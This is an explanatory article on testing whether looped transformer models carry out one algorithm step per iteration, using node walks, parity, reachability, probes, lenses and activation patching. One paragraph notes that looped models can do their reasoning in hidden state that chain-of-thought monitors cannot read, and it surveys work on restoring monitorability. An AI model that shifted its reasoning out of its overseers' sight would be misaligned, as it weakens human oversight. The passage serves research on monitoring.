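# Probing the intermediate iterations of looped models for the intended algorithm

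## Looped models and the claim that each iteration is one step

A looped model is a neural network that applies the same block of layers to its internal state several times before producing an answer. Most neural networks use each layer only once. Repeating a block adds computation without adding parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the repeated block resembles the body of a loop in a computer program, people often claim that a looped model carries out an algorithm, completing one step per iteration. Researchers test this claim by comparing the information in the network's internal state after each iteration with the values the algorithm would have at the corresponding step.

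### The parts of a looped model

Most looped models in current research are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or digits) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors form the hidden state. A layer is a function that takes in a hidden state and returns another of the same shape, usually using attention and a small feed-forward network. For each position, attention scores the relevance of the others and takes a weighted average of their contents, which moves information between positions. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that came in, and researchers look for intermediate results in this running sum, called the residual stream, as it passes from layer to layer.

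Write h(t) for the hidden state after t iterations and F for the shared block. The simplest looped model computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t)).

Many designs also supply the encoded input, e, at every iteration:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e).

This is called input injection. The hidden state changes from one iteration to the next while e stays fixed. Without injection, the hidden state has to carry both the question and any intermediate results through every iteration.

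*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the general layout of a looped model. Opening layers turn the input into an initial hidden state h(0), the looped core updates it, and closing layers turn the last hidden state into a prediction. The opening and closing layers, which some papers call the prelude and the coda, run once each, and a model can omit either.

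Effective depth is the number of layers in the shared block multiplied by the number of iterations, so a four-layer block applied eight times has an effective depth of 32. The natural comparison is an untied model, with 32 layers that each have their own weights. Both models do the same amount of computation per input, but the untied one has far more parameters. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models for this comparison, and the untied one had 25.72 million parameters while the looped one had 3.22 million.

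A looped model can do different things at different iterations, even though its weights stay the same. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single looped layer can reproduce an untied network with several distinct layers, provided the looped layer is wide enough. In effect, the looped layer contains the operations of all the distinct layers and switches between them from one iteration to the next. Some designs make this switching easier. Sesodia and colleagues, for example, add a learned vector to the hidden state to mark the current iteration. So a looped model might run a repeated procedure, or it might be a deep stack of different operations stored in less space.

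### A walk on a cycle of nodes

In a small task from Sesodia and colleagues, 16 numbered nodes form a random cycle, with exactly one arrow leaving each node. The model receives the 16 arrows in shuffled order, then a start node and a number of steps, and must name the node where the walk ends. If the walk starts at node 3 and has four steps, the arrows lead from 3 to 11, then 6, 2 and 9, so the correct answer is 9.

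The obvious reference algorithm follows one arrow at a time, and its reference states (the values it holds after each step) are 11, 6, 2 and 9. A model that performs one step per iteration would hold 11 after iteration 1, 6 after iteration 2, and so on.

A model could go faster than one step per iteration. In its first iteration, it could compute where two steps lead for every node at once. In its second, it could join pairs of these two-step jumps into four-step jumps.

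| Iteration | One step per iteration | Doubling the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |

Both procedures end at 9. A model that used its iterations like unrelated layers, and held nothing recognisable until the last one, would also end at 9. A test that scores only the answer cannot distinguish these models, no matter how many walks it includes.

### Where the claim comes from

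Much of the support for this claim is mathematical. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it runs a program, one instruction per iteration. The model's hidden state has a region for the program, a region for memory and a scratchpad. Every instruction subtracts one stored number from another, saves the result, and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or less. This one kind of instruction is enough to write any computer program.

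In each iteration, nine layers copy the current instruction into the scratchpad, fetch the two numbers, subtract, write the result back to memory and update the program counter, a pointer to the next instruction. Attention does the copying. Every position has a binary address made of +1s and −1s, and an address has a larger dot product with itself than with any other address. Attention can therefore pick out the position whose address is in the program counter. Running a thousand instructions takes a thousand iterations of the same nine layers. *Loom* (2026) also keeps the program in the state, separate from the weights.

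Saunshi and colleagues connected looping to chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers. They proved that for any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of such text, some looped transformer reaches the same output in m iterations. Their construction appends m blank positions to the input and keeps a counter, so that each iteration fills one more position. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also needs a wider hidden state and extra attention heads, so repetition alone does not account for the result.

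Zhou and Lu (2026) give the strictest version of this claim in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. They simulate an abstract computer with a block that runs L times for every token the model writes. They number the machine's successive records and prove that iteration l at position i starts from record L·i + l, counting iterations from zero. With L = 4, the four iterations at position 10 start from records 40, 41, 42 and 43, and the model then writes out record 44. The proof specifies what the hidden state contains at every point, so each iteration is exactly one step of the machine.

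Other constructions do more than one step per iteration. For a task close to the node walk, in which the model follows p links back through a string of letters, Saunshi and colleagues need only about log₂ p iterations (seven for 32 links). *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives a more general result. Under limits on memory and on how many inputs each operation takes, the number of iterations a looped transformer needs grows with the longest chain of operations that depend on one another, so a hundred independent additions can share an iteration. The length of a chain of thought instead grows with the total number of operations. Some researchers chose one step per iteration when they designed their weights, but the mathematics of looping does not require it.

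The claim also has an experimental source in the "deep thinking" work of Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021). *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* trained looped convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only neighbouring positions. One task was to report, at every position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with 10 iterations solved about 31% of 40-bit strings when run for 10 iterations, and over 90% when run for more. Networks with untied weights and up to 528 layers never exceeded 53%.

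The team also applied the final layers after every iteration to see what the network would have output if it had stopped there. On a 40-bit string, the early bits settled first and the last ones settled at iteration 11, much as if a simple program were moving along the string. Outputs on mazes also improved over the iterations.

### What weights can express and what training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Giannou and colleagues wrote that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Zhou and Lu suspect that the hidden steps between two tokens may be hard to learn, because ordinary training scores the tokens a model writes and doesn't directly supervise those steps. Their proof also assumes that the right entries are already in the model's memory when it begins.

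Only a few proofs address training. Le and colleagues describe two showing that a looped model learns an iterative algorithm. One is for gradient descent on linear regression, and the other is for the power method, which finds the main direction in a set of data. Both proofs concern simplified attention and particular data distributions.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, show how far the learned rule can drift from the ideal one. Their task is to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by some path. The model is a single attention block without the usual softmax, residual connection or feed-forward part, which makes it simple enough to solve exactly. Let P be a matrix that spreads information along one edge of the graph. Each iteration cubes the graph's contribution, so information reaches 3 edges after one iteration,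 9 after two and 27 after three. With s = 3^t, the state after t iterations is

h(t) = E + γ^((s − 1)/2) · (P^s − E).

Here E is a matrix whose entries are all equal, so it carries no information about the graph, and γ is a single number determined by the weights. If γ = 1, the model computes P^s, which is pure propagation and the ideal algorithm for the task. The weights can express it. Training with K iterations converges to a different value:

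γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1)).

δ is the error that remains after K iterations of pure propagation, averaged over the training graphs, and κ is the average number of components in a graph beyond the first. Whenever some error remains, γ falls below 1, because incomplete propagation adds to the loss and shrinking its result slightly towards the uniform matrix E reduces that loss.

The shrinkage barely matters at the training depth, but the exponent on γ grows from 13 after three iterations to 364 after six and 3,280 after eight. If training left the graph's share of the state at 0.99 of its full size after three iterations, it would be about 0.75 after six and 0.08 after eight. As that share shrinks, unconnected nodes start to look connected. Yang and colleagues trained a block for three iterations on paths of four nodes and then ran it on paths of 16. The model had learned a compromise suited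 to its iteration budget: with six iterations it recovered every connection, with fewer it missed some, and with too many it reported connections that did not exist.

This objection does not apply to the 2021 experiments, which used trained networks. Their weakness is that more than one procedure could produce improving outputs. Solving 40 bits in 11 iterations works out to between three and four bits per iteration, which is a poor match for a procedure that performs one addition at a time. The architecture also accounts for part of the left-to-right pattern. Each pass through the block carries information at most four positions along the string, and the opening and closing layers together add four more. The last output bit depends on the first input bit, 39 positions away, so no network with this architecture could reliably get it right before the ninth iteration, whatever method it used.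 Schwarzschild and colleagues presented their results as raising a question about algorithms, not as a definitive answer.

Accuracy comparisons also don't show what each iteration computes. Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer block with 12 iterations to add 32 three-digit numbers. It was right 99.6% of the time, against 100% for 12 untied layers and 0% for one layer used once. These results are good evidence that the task needs depth but not many parameters, but they don't show what the state contained after iteration 5, for example.

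### Why the answer matters

The claim is most immediately useful for running a model for more iterations than it ran in training. If each iteration follows one arrow, a model trained on eight-step walks should manage a twelve-step walk with four more iterations. If the block has learned a compromise like the one in Yang and colleagues' graphs, the extra iterations may help for a while and then make the result worse. Even if the block follows exactly one arrow per iteration, it holds 9 after the fourth iteration, and a fifth would move it to the next node unless it has also learned to count its steps and stay at 9. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a correct maze solution change after further iterations.

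When to stop the loop also depends on what each iteration computes. Some rules stop it when the output barely changes between iterations, and others when a learned exit probability passes a threshold. The language models Huginn and Ouro use rules of these kinds. Le and colleagues warn that neither confidence nor stability guarantees a correct answer. In the node walk, a model that takes one step per iteration could output node 6 with full confidence after iteration 2, because 6 is the right intermediate state. A rule based on confidence would then stop the loop and return the wrong answer. For a model that doubles its jumps, stopping after iteration 2 would be correct.

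Looped models also raise a problem for oversight. When a language model reasons in text, a person or another program can read the text and look for signs of trouble, but a looped model can do much of that reasoning in its hidden state. In Zhou and Lu's construction, a reader sees only every L-th record. Zhou and Lu conjecture that in real models, too, the length of the visible reasoning may be a poor guide to the amount of computation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in looped language models. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) addresses a related family of models, which reason in vectors instead of words. It considers classifiers trained on the hidden state, and tools that translate the state into words, as substitutes for reading the text. It is unclear whether either restores what a monitor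 loses. Both would be easier to use on a model that performed one step per iteration, since a monitor would know which iteration to inspect for each step.

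## Deciding what each iteration should contain

To test whether a looped model runs an algorithm, a tester first has to write down what the hidden state should contain after each iteration. Most problems have several correct algorithms, which reach the same answer through different intermediate values. The node walk could be solved by following one arrow at a time or by doubling the jump. A tester who writes down only one of these may wrongly conclude that a model running the other runs no algorithm.

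### Three ways to compute running parity

In the bit-string task from Schwarzschild and colleagues, each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s in the input up to and including that position is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

A serial algorithm goes from left to right and adds one bit to the running parity in each iteration. After t iterations the first t positions are correct, so this string takes eight iterations.

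A parallel scan works on all positions at once. In the first round, each position compares its bit with the bit one place to the left and stores 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the second round it does the same with the stored value two places to the left, and in the third with the value four places to the left. After r rounds, each position holds the parity of the 2^r bits ending there. Near the start of the string, those bits include every bit so far, so the first 2, 4 and 8 positions are correct after one, two and three rounds.

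*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed another shortcut, in which one transformer layer computes every running parity regardless of the string's length. The layer's attention counts the 1s up to each position (1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 here), and its feed-forward network keeps only whether each count is odd.

The table shows the three algorithms at one round per iteration, with finished positions in bold. The serial version leaves the original bits in positions it has not reached.

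| After iteration | Serial | Parallel scan | Constant-depth shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | **1 1** 1 0 1 1 1 0 | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** |
| 2 | **1 1** 1 1 0 1 0 0 | **1 1 0 1** 0 1 0 1 | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** |
| 3 | **1 1 0** 1 0 1 0 0 | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** |
| 8 | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** |

With the shortcut, every position is correct after the first iteration, so the prefix of correct positions doesn't grow over the other seven.

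Parity is an awkward test because positions the algorithm has not reached are still correct by chance half the time, averaged over many strings. After three iterations, the serial algorithm has finished three positions, but six of the eight bits are correct. Even the unbroken run of correct bits extends past the frontier (the boundary between finished and unfinished positions) by about one position on average.

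Eight bits are also too few to separate some candidates. Liu and colleagues mention solutions that perform several consecutive steps in each layer. A model that performs two steps per iteration has 2, 4 and 6 positions right after one, two and three iterations, while the scan has 2, 4 and 8, so the two differ only at the third iteration. On 64 bits, the scan finishes in six iterations and the two-step version in 32. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, therefore classify models by whether the iteration at which the output settles stays constant, grows with the logarithm of the length, or grows in proportion to the length.

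The scan is a realistic candidate for a looped model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can do any task of this kind, where a machine with a fixed amount of memory reads a string, in a number of iterations that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. Their construction repeats a block of eight layers and resets intermediate values to zero after use, so that leftovers from one iteration don't corrupt the next. A good reference therefore specifies when each value should appear in the hidden state and how long it should stay there. If a value from iteration 2 is gone by iteration 4, the model may have cleared it after using it.

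### Reachability on a chain

Graph problems offer a similar choice. Suppose nodes 0 to 8 form a chain with eight edges, and the question is whether node 8 is reachable from node 0. Breadth-first search starts at node 0 and in each round adds every node one edge away from a node it has already reached, so it needs eight rounds to reach node 8.

Repeated squaring keeps a matrix R whose entry for each pair of nodes is 1 if the algorithm has found a path from the first to the second. At the start, R contains the graph's edges, and every node counts as reaching itself. Squaring R connects two nodes whenever the first reaches some middle node and that node reaches the second. The longest path R can cover therefore grows from one edge to two, four and eight, so three rounds are enough.

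The two algorithms differ in speed and in which facts they compute. After two rounds, breadth-first search from node 0 has found nodes 1 and 2, while squaring has connected 26 of the 36 pairs, including 4 and 8. Breadth-first search from node 0 does not use the fact that node 4 reaches node 8, so finding it in the hidden state after two iterations would be good evidence for squaring.

The paper that introduced the Ouro language models gives an explicit construction for squaring. In it, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, consider a graph with some of its edges in the prompt and the rest in the model's weights. Each node has one token. Half of the token's vector identifies the node, and the other half lists the nodes it can reach. In every iteration, each node attends to the nodes on its list and collects their lists, which amounts to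 squaring R. The feed-forward network then adds the edges from the weights. If A is the matrix of those edges and ∨ means "or", the update is

R ← R ∨ R² ∨ A.

Softmax attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant nodes, so the construction needs a cutoff. In a graph of n nodes, every node on the list gets at least 1/n of the attention, and all the others together get at most 1/(4n), so a cutoff of 1/(2n) separates them.

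The number of iterations needed is 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉, where D is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. The chain of eight edges needs four iterations, one more than plain squaring, because the edges in the weights only enter R at the end of the first iteration. Further iterations leave the finished matrix unchanged.

The intermediate states depend on which edges are in the prompt and which are in the weights. Suppose the prompt contains the first four edges of the chain and the weights contain the last four. After two iterations, R connects nodes 0 and 4, which are four edges apart, but in the second half of the chain it connects only nodes up to two edges apart. Zhu and colleagues prove that after i iterations R contains every path of up to 2^(i−1) edges, and they note that it may contain longer ones. A tester who expected one maximum path length per iteration would wrongly report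 errors in a correct implementation. Running the reference algorithm on each test input and recording every value is safer.

This construction is a candidate for what a looped model might do, but it isn't evidence that Ouro does it. It differs from Ouro in two ways: every token can attend to every other, whereas Ouro's tokens attend only to earlier ones, and it uses the threshold instead of Ouro's normalisation.

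A model could also follow one algorithm in its written text and another in its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs an ordinary transformer that writes out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. Before each move, the layers check which available branches have the target within a certain distance. Each extra layer doubles the radius of this check, and with k layers the model looks 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead, which is nine edges with six layers and 17 with seven. The text would show a search that moves one edge at a time, so a tester who took the reference states from the text would look for the wrong values in the layers.

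### Signatures in ordinary transformers

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) predicted the measurements that several algorithms would produce, then compared these predictions with measurements from trained models. The models' task was to track the order of three or five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. The models were ordinary transformers, so the predictions are for each layer, but they also apply to the iterations of a looped model.

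Li and colleagues used probing and patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the hidden state, in this case the current order of the objects. Patching replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. At a chosen layer, they then restored the original hidden states at the first few positions and checked whether the original answer returned. The number of positions they had to restore shows how far information about the first rearrangement had travelled by that layer.

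| Algorithm | Positions where a probe finds the right order | Positions to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | One more with each layer | One more with each layer |
| Parallel scan | Twice as many with each layer | Twice as many with each layer |
| Constant-depth shortcut | All of them after a fixed number of layers | Only the first at early layers, the whole sequence afterwards |
| Parity first, then scan | Twice as many with each layer, but parity everywhere after a fixed number of layers | As for the scan if the change kept the parity, otherwise as for the shortcut |

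The last algorithm uses the fact that every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps. It first counts the odd rearrangements, which gives the parity of the result in a few layers and rules out half of the possible orders. A scan then finds the correct order among the remaining half.

Li and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Some matched the scan and others matched the parity-first version, even when two runs differed only in the order of their training data. The team found no evidence of the serial algorithm or the pure shortcut. Probing and patching always gave the same classification, and the models' errors were consistent with it. As sequences grew longer, the parity-first models got the exact order wrong while still getting its parity right, whereas the scan models began to get both wrong at the same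 length.

Li and colleagues describe these signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A model that lacks an algorithm's signature is probably not running that algorithm, but a model that has it could be running a different algorithm with the same signature. The result therefore depends on how complete the list of candidates is. They knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-first algorithm, and without it on the list, they might have taken the models that matched it for faulty scans.

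### Choosing a task

A suitable task has a known correct value at every step. Sesodia and colleagues chose the node walk for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues require an output at every position so that each partial result has a right answer. Ordinary text rarely has known intermediate values. For example, we don't know what a model should have computed halfway through predicting the next word of a novel.

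The task should also have no shorter route to the answer. On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 steps forward lead to the same node as four steps back, so no walk needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues therefore analysed mainly walks of up to eight steps. When they examined a model with 16 iterations on 12-step walks, it passed through the forward nodes in order. They also trained models on cycles of 32 nodes, where going backwards is never shorter for walks of up to 15 steps, but this task was much harder and no model mastered walks of more than six steps.

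*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tests eight-step walks on ten-node cycles, where walking two steps backward reaches the same node. The final answer alone therefore could not rule out a backward walk. But the output after each iteration advanced mainly one node at a time in some cases and two in others, which is easy to see on such a small cycle.

For running products, where each position combines all the inputs so far, the shortcuts available depend on the operation. Parity has one because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so counting the 1s is enough. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for tracking a walker who moves left or right along a line and stays put when it hits a wall at either end. The solution works for any number of moves, even though the task seems to need step-by-step tracking. For rearrangements of five objects, however, they showed that no reasonably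 sized constant-depth shortcut exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The scan is possible for every choice of operation, though, because the proof by Merrill and Sabharwal covers them all. A tester therefore can't force a model to work serially by picking a hard enough task of this kind, and has to look at the intermediate states to tell whether the model is working serially or using the scan.

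Guesses should also score low. A random guess is right half the time for parity, once in 16 for the node walk and once in 120 for rearrangements of five objects. The fairest baseline is the best shortcut, which can do better than a random guess. Sesodia and colleagues put five questions about the same cycle in each prompt, all with the same number of steps, and the start nodes could repeat. A model that copied earlier answers would get about 36% on the last question. They scored trained models on the first question, where there are no earlier answers to copy. The node walk has another advantage because a walk of up to 15 steps never visits a node twice. If node 6 appears in the hidden state, it can belong to only one step, whereas a parity of 1 could belong to several.

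### Four grades of agreement

With a suitable task and a list of candidate algorithms, a tester can grade how closely a model agrees with each algorithm. There are four grades, each harder to reach by accident than the one before.

*Same answers* means that the model and the algorithm give the same final output. This cannot separate two correct algorithms.

*Same errors* means that the model and the algorithm also fail on the same inputs and in the same way. One way to test this is to stop the loop early. After four iterations on a 64-bit string, a serial model should have the first four positions right and a scan should have the first 16, with later positions at chance. Another is to use inputs on which the algorithm fails. For example, dead-end filling, which solves mazes by closing off dead ends, fails on mazes with loops, so a model that solves those mazes is doing something else.

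*Same intermediate states* means that the reference algorithm's values appear in the hidden state, in the right order and at the right positions. A value can appear there without the model using it. The tester has to decide in advance how strict to be about timing, because a model with six iterations cannot complete an eight-step walk at one step per iteration. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* reports irregular speeds for such a model.

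*Same response to intervention* means that if the tester changes an intermediate value, the model produces the same final result as the algorithm would from the changed value. In the parity example, the tester could flip the value at position 3 after the first iteration and let the loop finish.

| Algorithm | Positions that change in the final output | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 3 to 8 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
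| Parallel scan | 3, 5 and 7 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Constant-depth shortcut | 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 |

The serial algorithm still has to read that bit, so the mistake affects everything from position 3 onwards. In the scan, position 3 passes its value two places to the right in the second round and four places in the third. The shortcut has already finished, and no other position reads the changed value. The three algorithms, which gave the same output before the intervention, now give three different outputs.

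These predictions assume that the changed value is the model's only copy. With input injection, the model receives the original bits again at every iteration and could use them to restore the changed value. The tester would then see no change, even if the model had been running one of these algorithms. The reference therefore has to specify what the model can reread from its input and what it has to carry in its hidden state.

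## Decoding the state and testing whether it is used

A list of reference states is only useful if a tester can look for the same values inside the model. The hidden state's contents are unlabeled. In the node-walk models of Sesodia and colleagues, each token has a vector of 256 numbers, and no single number represents the current node. Testers therefore first decode the state with a trained classifier or the model's own output layer. They then change the state to find out whether the model depends on what they decoded.

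### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies a hidden-state vector h by a matrix and adds an offset:

scores = W·h + b.

For the node walk, W has 16 rows, one per node, and the probe predicts the node with the highest score. The tester runs the model on thousands of walks, saves h, and labels each saved h with the node that the reference algorithm holds after a given step, such as step 2. The tester then fits W and b to predict the label, keeping the model's weights fixed. If the probe predicts the right node on new walks, the state contains that node in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

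The tester has to choose which token's vector to read. Sesodia and colleagues read the space after the question mark, because the model predicts the first digit of its answer from there. This assumes that the model also works through the walk at that position. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, compared two kinds of looped transformer on walks through a network of entities joined by named relations. One kind updated the current entity at the answer position. The other passed it from one relation token to the next, so a probe on the answer position alone would miss the intermediate entities. It is safer to try every position on one set of walks, choose the best, and report its accuracy on another set.

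The tester also chooses when to read the state. For a four-layer block run for eight iterations, reading the input and the end of each iteration gives nine states, while reading the input and the output of every layer gives 33. Nine states are enough to check whether step 3 is present after iteration 3, but too few for a model that computes several steps in one iteration, because those steps would all seem to appear at once.

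Standard tools for recording a model's states attach a recorder to a layer, but in a looped model the same layer runs many times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, warn that such a recorder keeps only the last iteration's state and gives no error. They treat each run of a layer as a separate layer.

Finally, the tester can fit a separate probe for each iteration or one probe for all of them. Sesodia and colleagues fitted one for every combination of depth and step, which makes 264 probes for an eight-step walk. Separate probes can find a node even if the model stores it differently at each iteration. A shared probe tests the stricter claim that the same pattern of numbers stands for node 6 after iterations 2 and 5. Its success would be consistent with a block that repeats one operation on its own output, but such a block could also make the probe fail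 by changing the storage format in a regular way.

A shared probe can also score well just by recognising the iteration. For example, the number of nodes that breadth-first search has reached grows every round, so a probe that could only tell iteration 5 from iteration 2 would still predict this number fairly well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a state's position within a written chain of thought predicts part of the label. It uses two control probes. One learns a fixed random label for each position, which it can only do by recognising the position. The other learns real labels shuffled among states from the same position, so it can use only the position to predict them. Both controls work for looped models with iterations in place of positions.

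### Selectivity and its controls

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Sesodia and colleagues fit a second probe of the same kind to shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on shuffled labels.

If the real probe scores 0.70 and the shuffled one 0.06, which is about chance for 16 nodes, selectivity is 0.64. Sesodia and colleagues count a node as decodable if its selectivity is at least 0.5, so this node would pass. The threshold is a convention, and a node with a selectivity of 0.33 fails even though the probe does far better than chance.

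The measure comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which used a more demanding control. Hewitt and Liang probed a language model for parts of speech, and for the control they gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed, random tag. A probe can learn that task by recognising words and memorising their tags, which also works on the test sentences because the same words appear there.

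| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest one could have reached its score mostly by memorising.

Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so no probe, however powerful, can predict them on new walks. The shuffled score therefore measures chance, and a selectivity of 0.64 doesn't rule out that the probe computed the answer itself.

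Suppose the model has copied all 16 arrows and the start node into the answer position but hasn't followed any arrow. Hewitt and Liang point out that when a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A probe with several layers could look up the arrow from 3 to 11, then the arrow from 11 to 6, and report node 6. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model had taken the two steps that the probe took.

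A linear probe can't do this, because it only adds up fixed contributions. In the copied state, the arrow from 3 to 11 adds the same amount to the score for node 11 whether the walk starts at node 3 or node 8, so no choice of weights can pick out the arrow that leaves the start node. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the start node with the arrows, which is most of the computation the task requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, likewise recommends the simplest probe that will do. It cites a result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the tester's choice.

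*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags create an unnatural task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never varies, so the best strategy is memorisation. The equivalent for walks would be to give each start node a fixed random label. This would test whether the probe can memorise 16 pairs of start nodes and labels, which has little to do with following arrows.

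Two other controls are more useful here. One is to run the same probes on an untrained model. Even with random weights, attention mixes parts of the prompt into the answer position, and a probe that could solve the walk from this mixture would score well. When Sesodia and colleagues ran this control for a looped model, every probe on the untrained model scored within 0.008 of chance. This shows that the signal depends on training. But a trained model could still gather the arrows without following them, so the probe should still be linear.

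The other control is how the tester splits the data. Each node-walk prompt asks five questions about one cycle, so if 80% of the questions are randomly assigned to fitting, 99.8% of the test questions share a prompt with at least one fitting question. A probe could then recognise the cycle and reuse what it learned about it. Sesodia and colleagues began with this kind of split and later assigned whole prompts to either fitting or testing. In the looped run that they probed both ways, each step became decodable at nearly the same depth under both splits, so the leak had little effect. It could matter more on small graphs. There are about 1.3 trillion different cycles of 16 nodes but only 24 of five nodes, so a tester working with five would have to deliberately hold some cycles out of fitting.

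### The logit lens and the coda lens

Instead of training a probe, a tester can pass an intermediate state to the model's own output layer. Let N be the final normalisation, which rescales a vector, U the output matrix, which turns it into a score for each token, and C the closing layers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, define two ways to do this for Huginn:

logit lens: U·N(h)

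coda lens: U·N(C(N(h)))

In a model without closing layers, the two lenses are the same. Neither needs training, so neither can learn the task from the tester's labels. The lens that follows the model's normal route to its output is also easy to check, because after the last iteration it must reproduce the model's actual answer.

Some answers span more than one token. In the node-walk models, a lens that scored only the first digit of node 11 would confuse it with nodes 1, 10 and 12. Sesodia and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of all the digits and of the character that ends the answer.

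A lens can miss a value that a probe finds, because the output matrix only responds to some patterns in the state. For example, the first 16 numbers of h might hold a node in the format that the output layer reads, and the next 16 might hold the node that the model is working on. If U has zeros for the second group, the logit lens shows nothing useful until the model copies its answer into the first group. A probe fits its own weights, so it finds the working node before the model copies it. Something similar probably happened in Sesodia and colleagues' runs, where the lens followed the walk in only one seed for each iteration budget, while probes found the steps in most seeds.

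The lens's narrowness can also help a tester identify the current node. When a walk moves from node 11 to node 6, a probe can often still find node 11 for about two more iterations, while the lens, where it works, shows only node 6. Probes are more useful for finding everything the state contains.

The coda lens has a different weakness, which is that the closing layers contain attention and feed-forward networks and so can do some of the task themselves. If the coda lens shows node 9, the loop might have reached node 9, or it might have reached node 2 and the coda computed the last step. The closing layers are also suited to the kind of state that normally reaches them. In Huginn, Lu and colleagues decoded one state from the last layer of the loop with both lenses. The logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. For the first layer, the logit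 lens gave more digits.

Some newer lenses translate the state before passing it to the output layer. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer by matching the model's final prediction. On the node walk, this training would push it to show node 9 after iteration 2, when the correct intermediate node is 6. Barez and colleagues report that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens instead calculates how a small change in the state affects a later state, averaged over many prompts. Wang and Reid found that it works only over a short range in looped models. When the later state was Ouro's final state, the lens showed little but punctuation for the first three of four iterations. It showed meaningful content from the second iteration on when the later state was instead the one at the end of each iteration.

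These methods show only that information is present. It could be left over from earlier computation, and later iterations might never use it. It could also be the right value in a form that the model can no longer use. In one model Liang and colleagues studied, an entity that had been through extra iterations was still readable 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038.

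### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses part of its state. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves the state at chosen positions after a chosen iteration. They then run the model on a second prompt, the receiver, up to the same iteration, replace its state at those positions with the donor's, and run the remaining iterations.

The simplest patching test for the node walk uses two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. If the model gives the donor's answer after patching, the patched positions control the result. But those positions could have held the donor's current node, its start node or its finished answer, since any of these would produce the same output.

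A donor prompt with a different cycle can distinguish some of these cases. Suppose both walks start at node 3 and take four steps. The receiver's arrows lead to 11, 6, 2 and 9, and the donor's lead to 5, 11, 14 and 8. The tester patches the donor's state into the receiver run after iteration 2. If the model takes one step per iteration, that state would hold node 11. Two more steps along the receiver's arrows would lead through node 6 to node 2, which differs from both the receiver's own answer, 9, and the donor's, 8.

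| Final answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2 | The patch carried the current node, and later iterations moved it along the receiver's arrows |
| 8 | The patch carried the donor's finished answer, or enough of the donor's arrows to reach it |
| 9 | The model didn't use the patched state, or rebuilt the original from another source |
| Any other node | The patch disrupted the computation, or the model was at a different step than the tester assumed |

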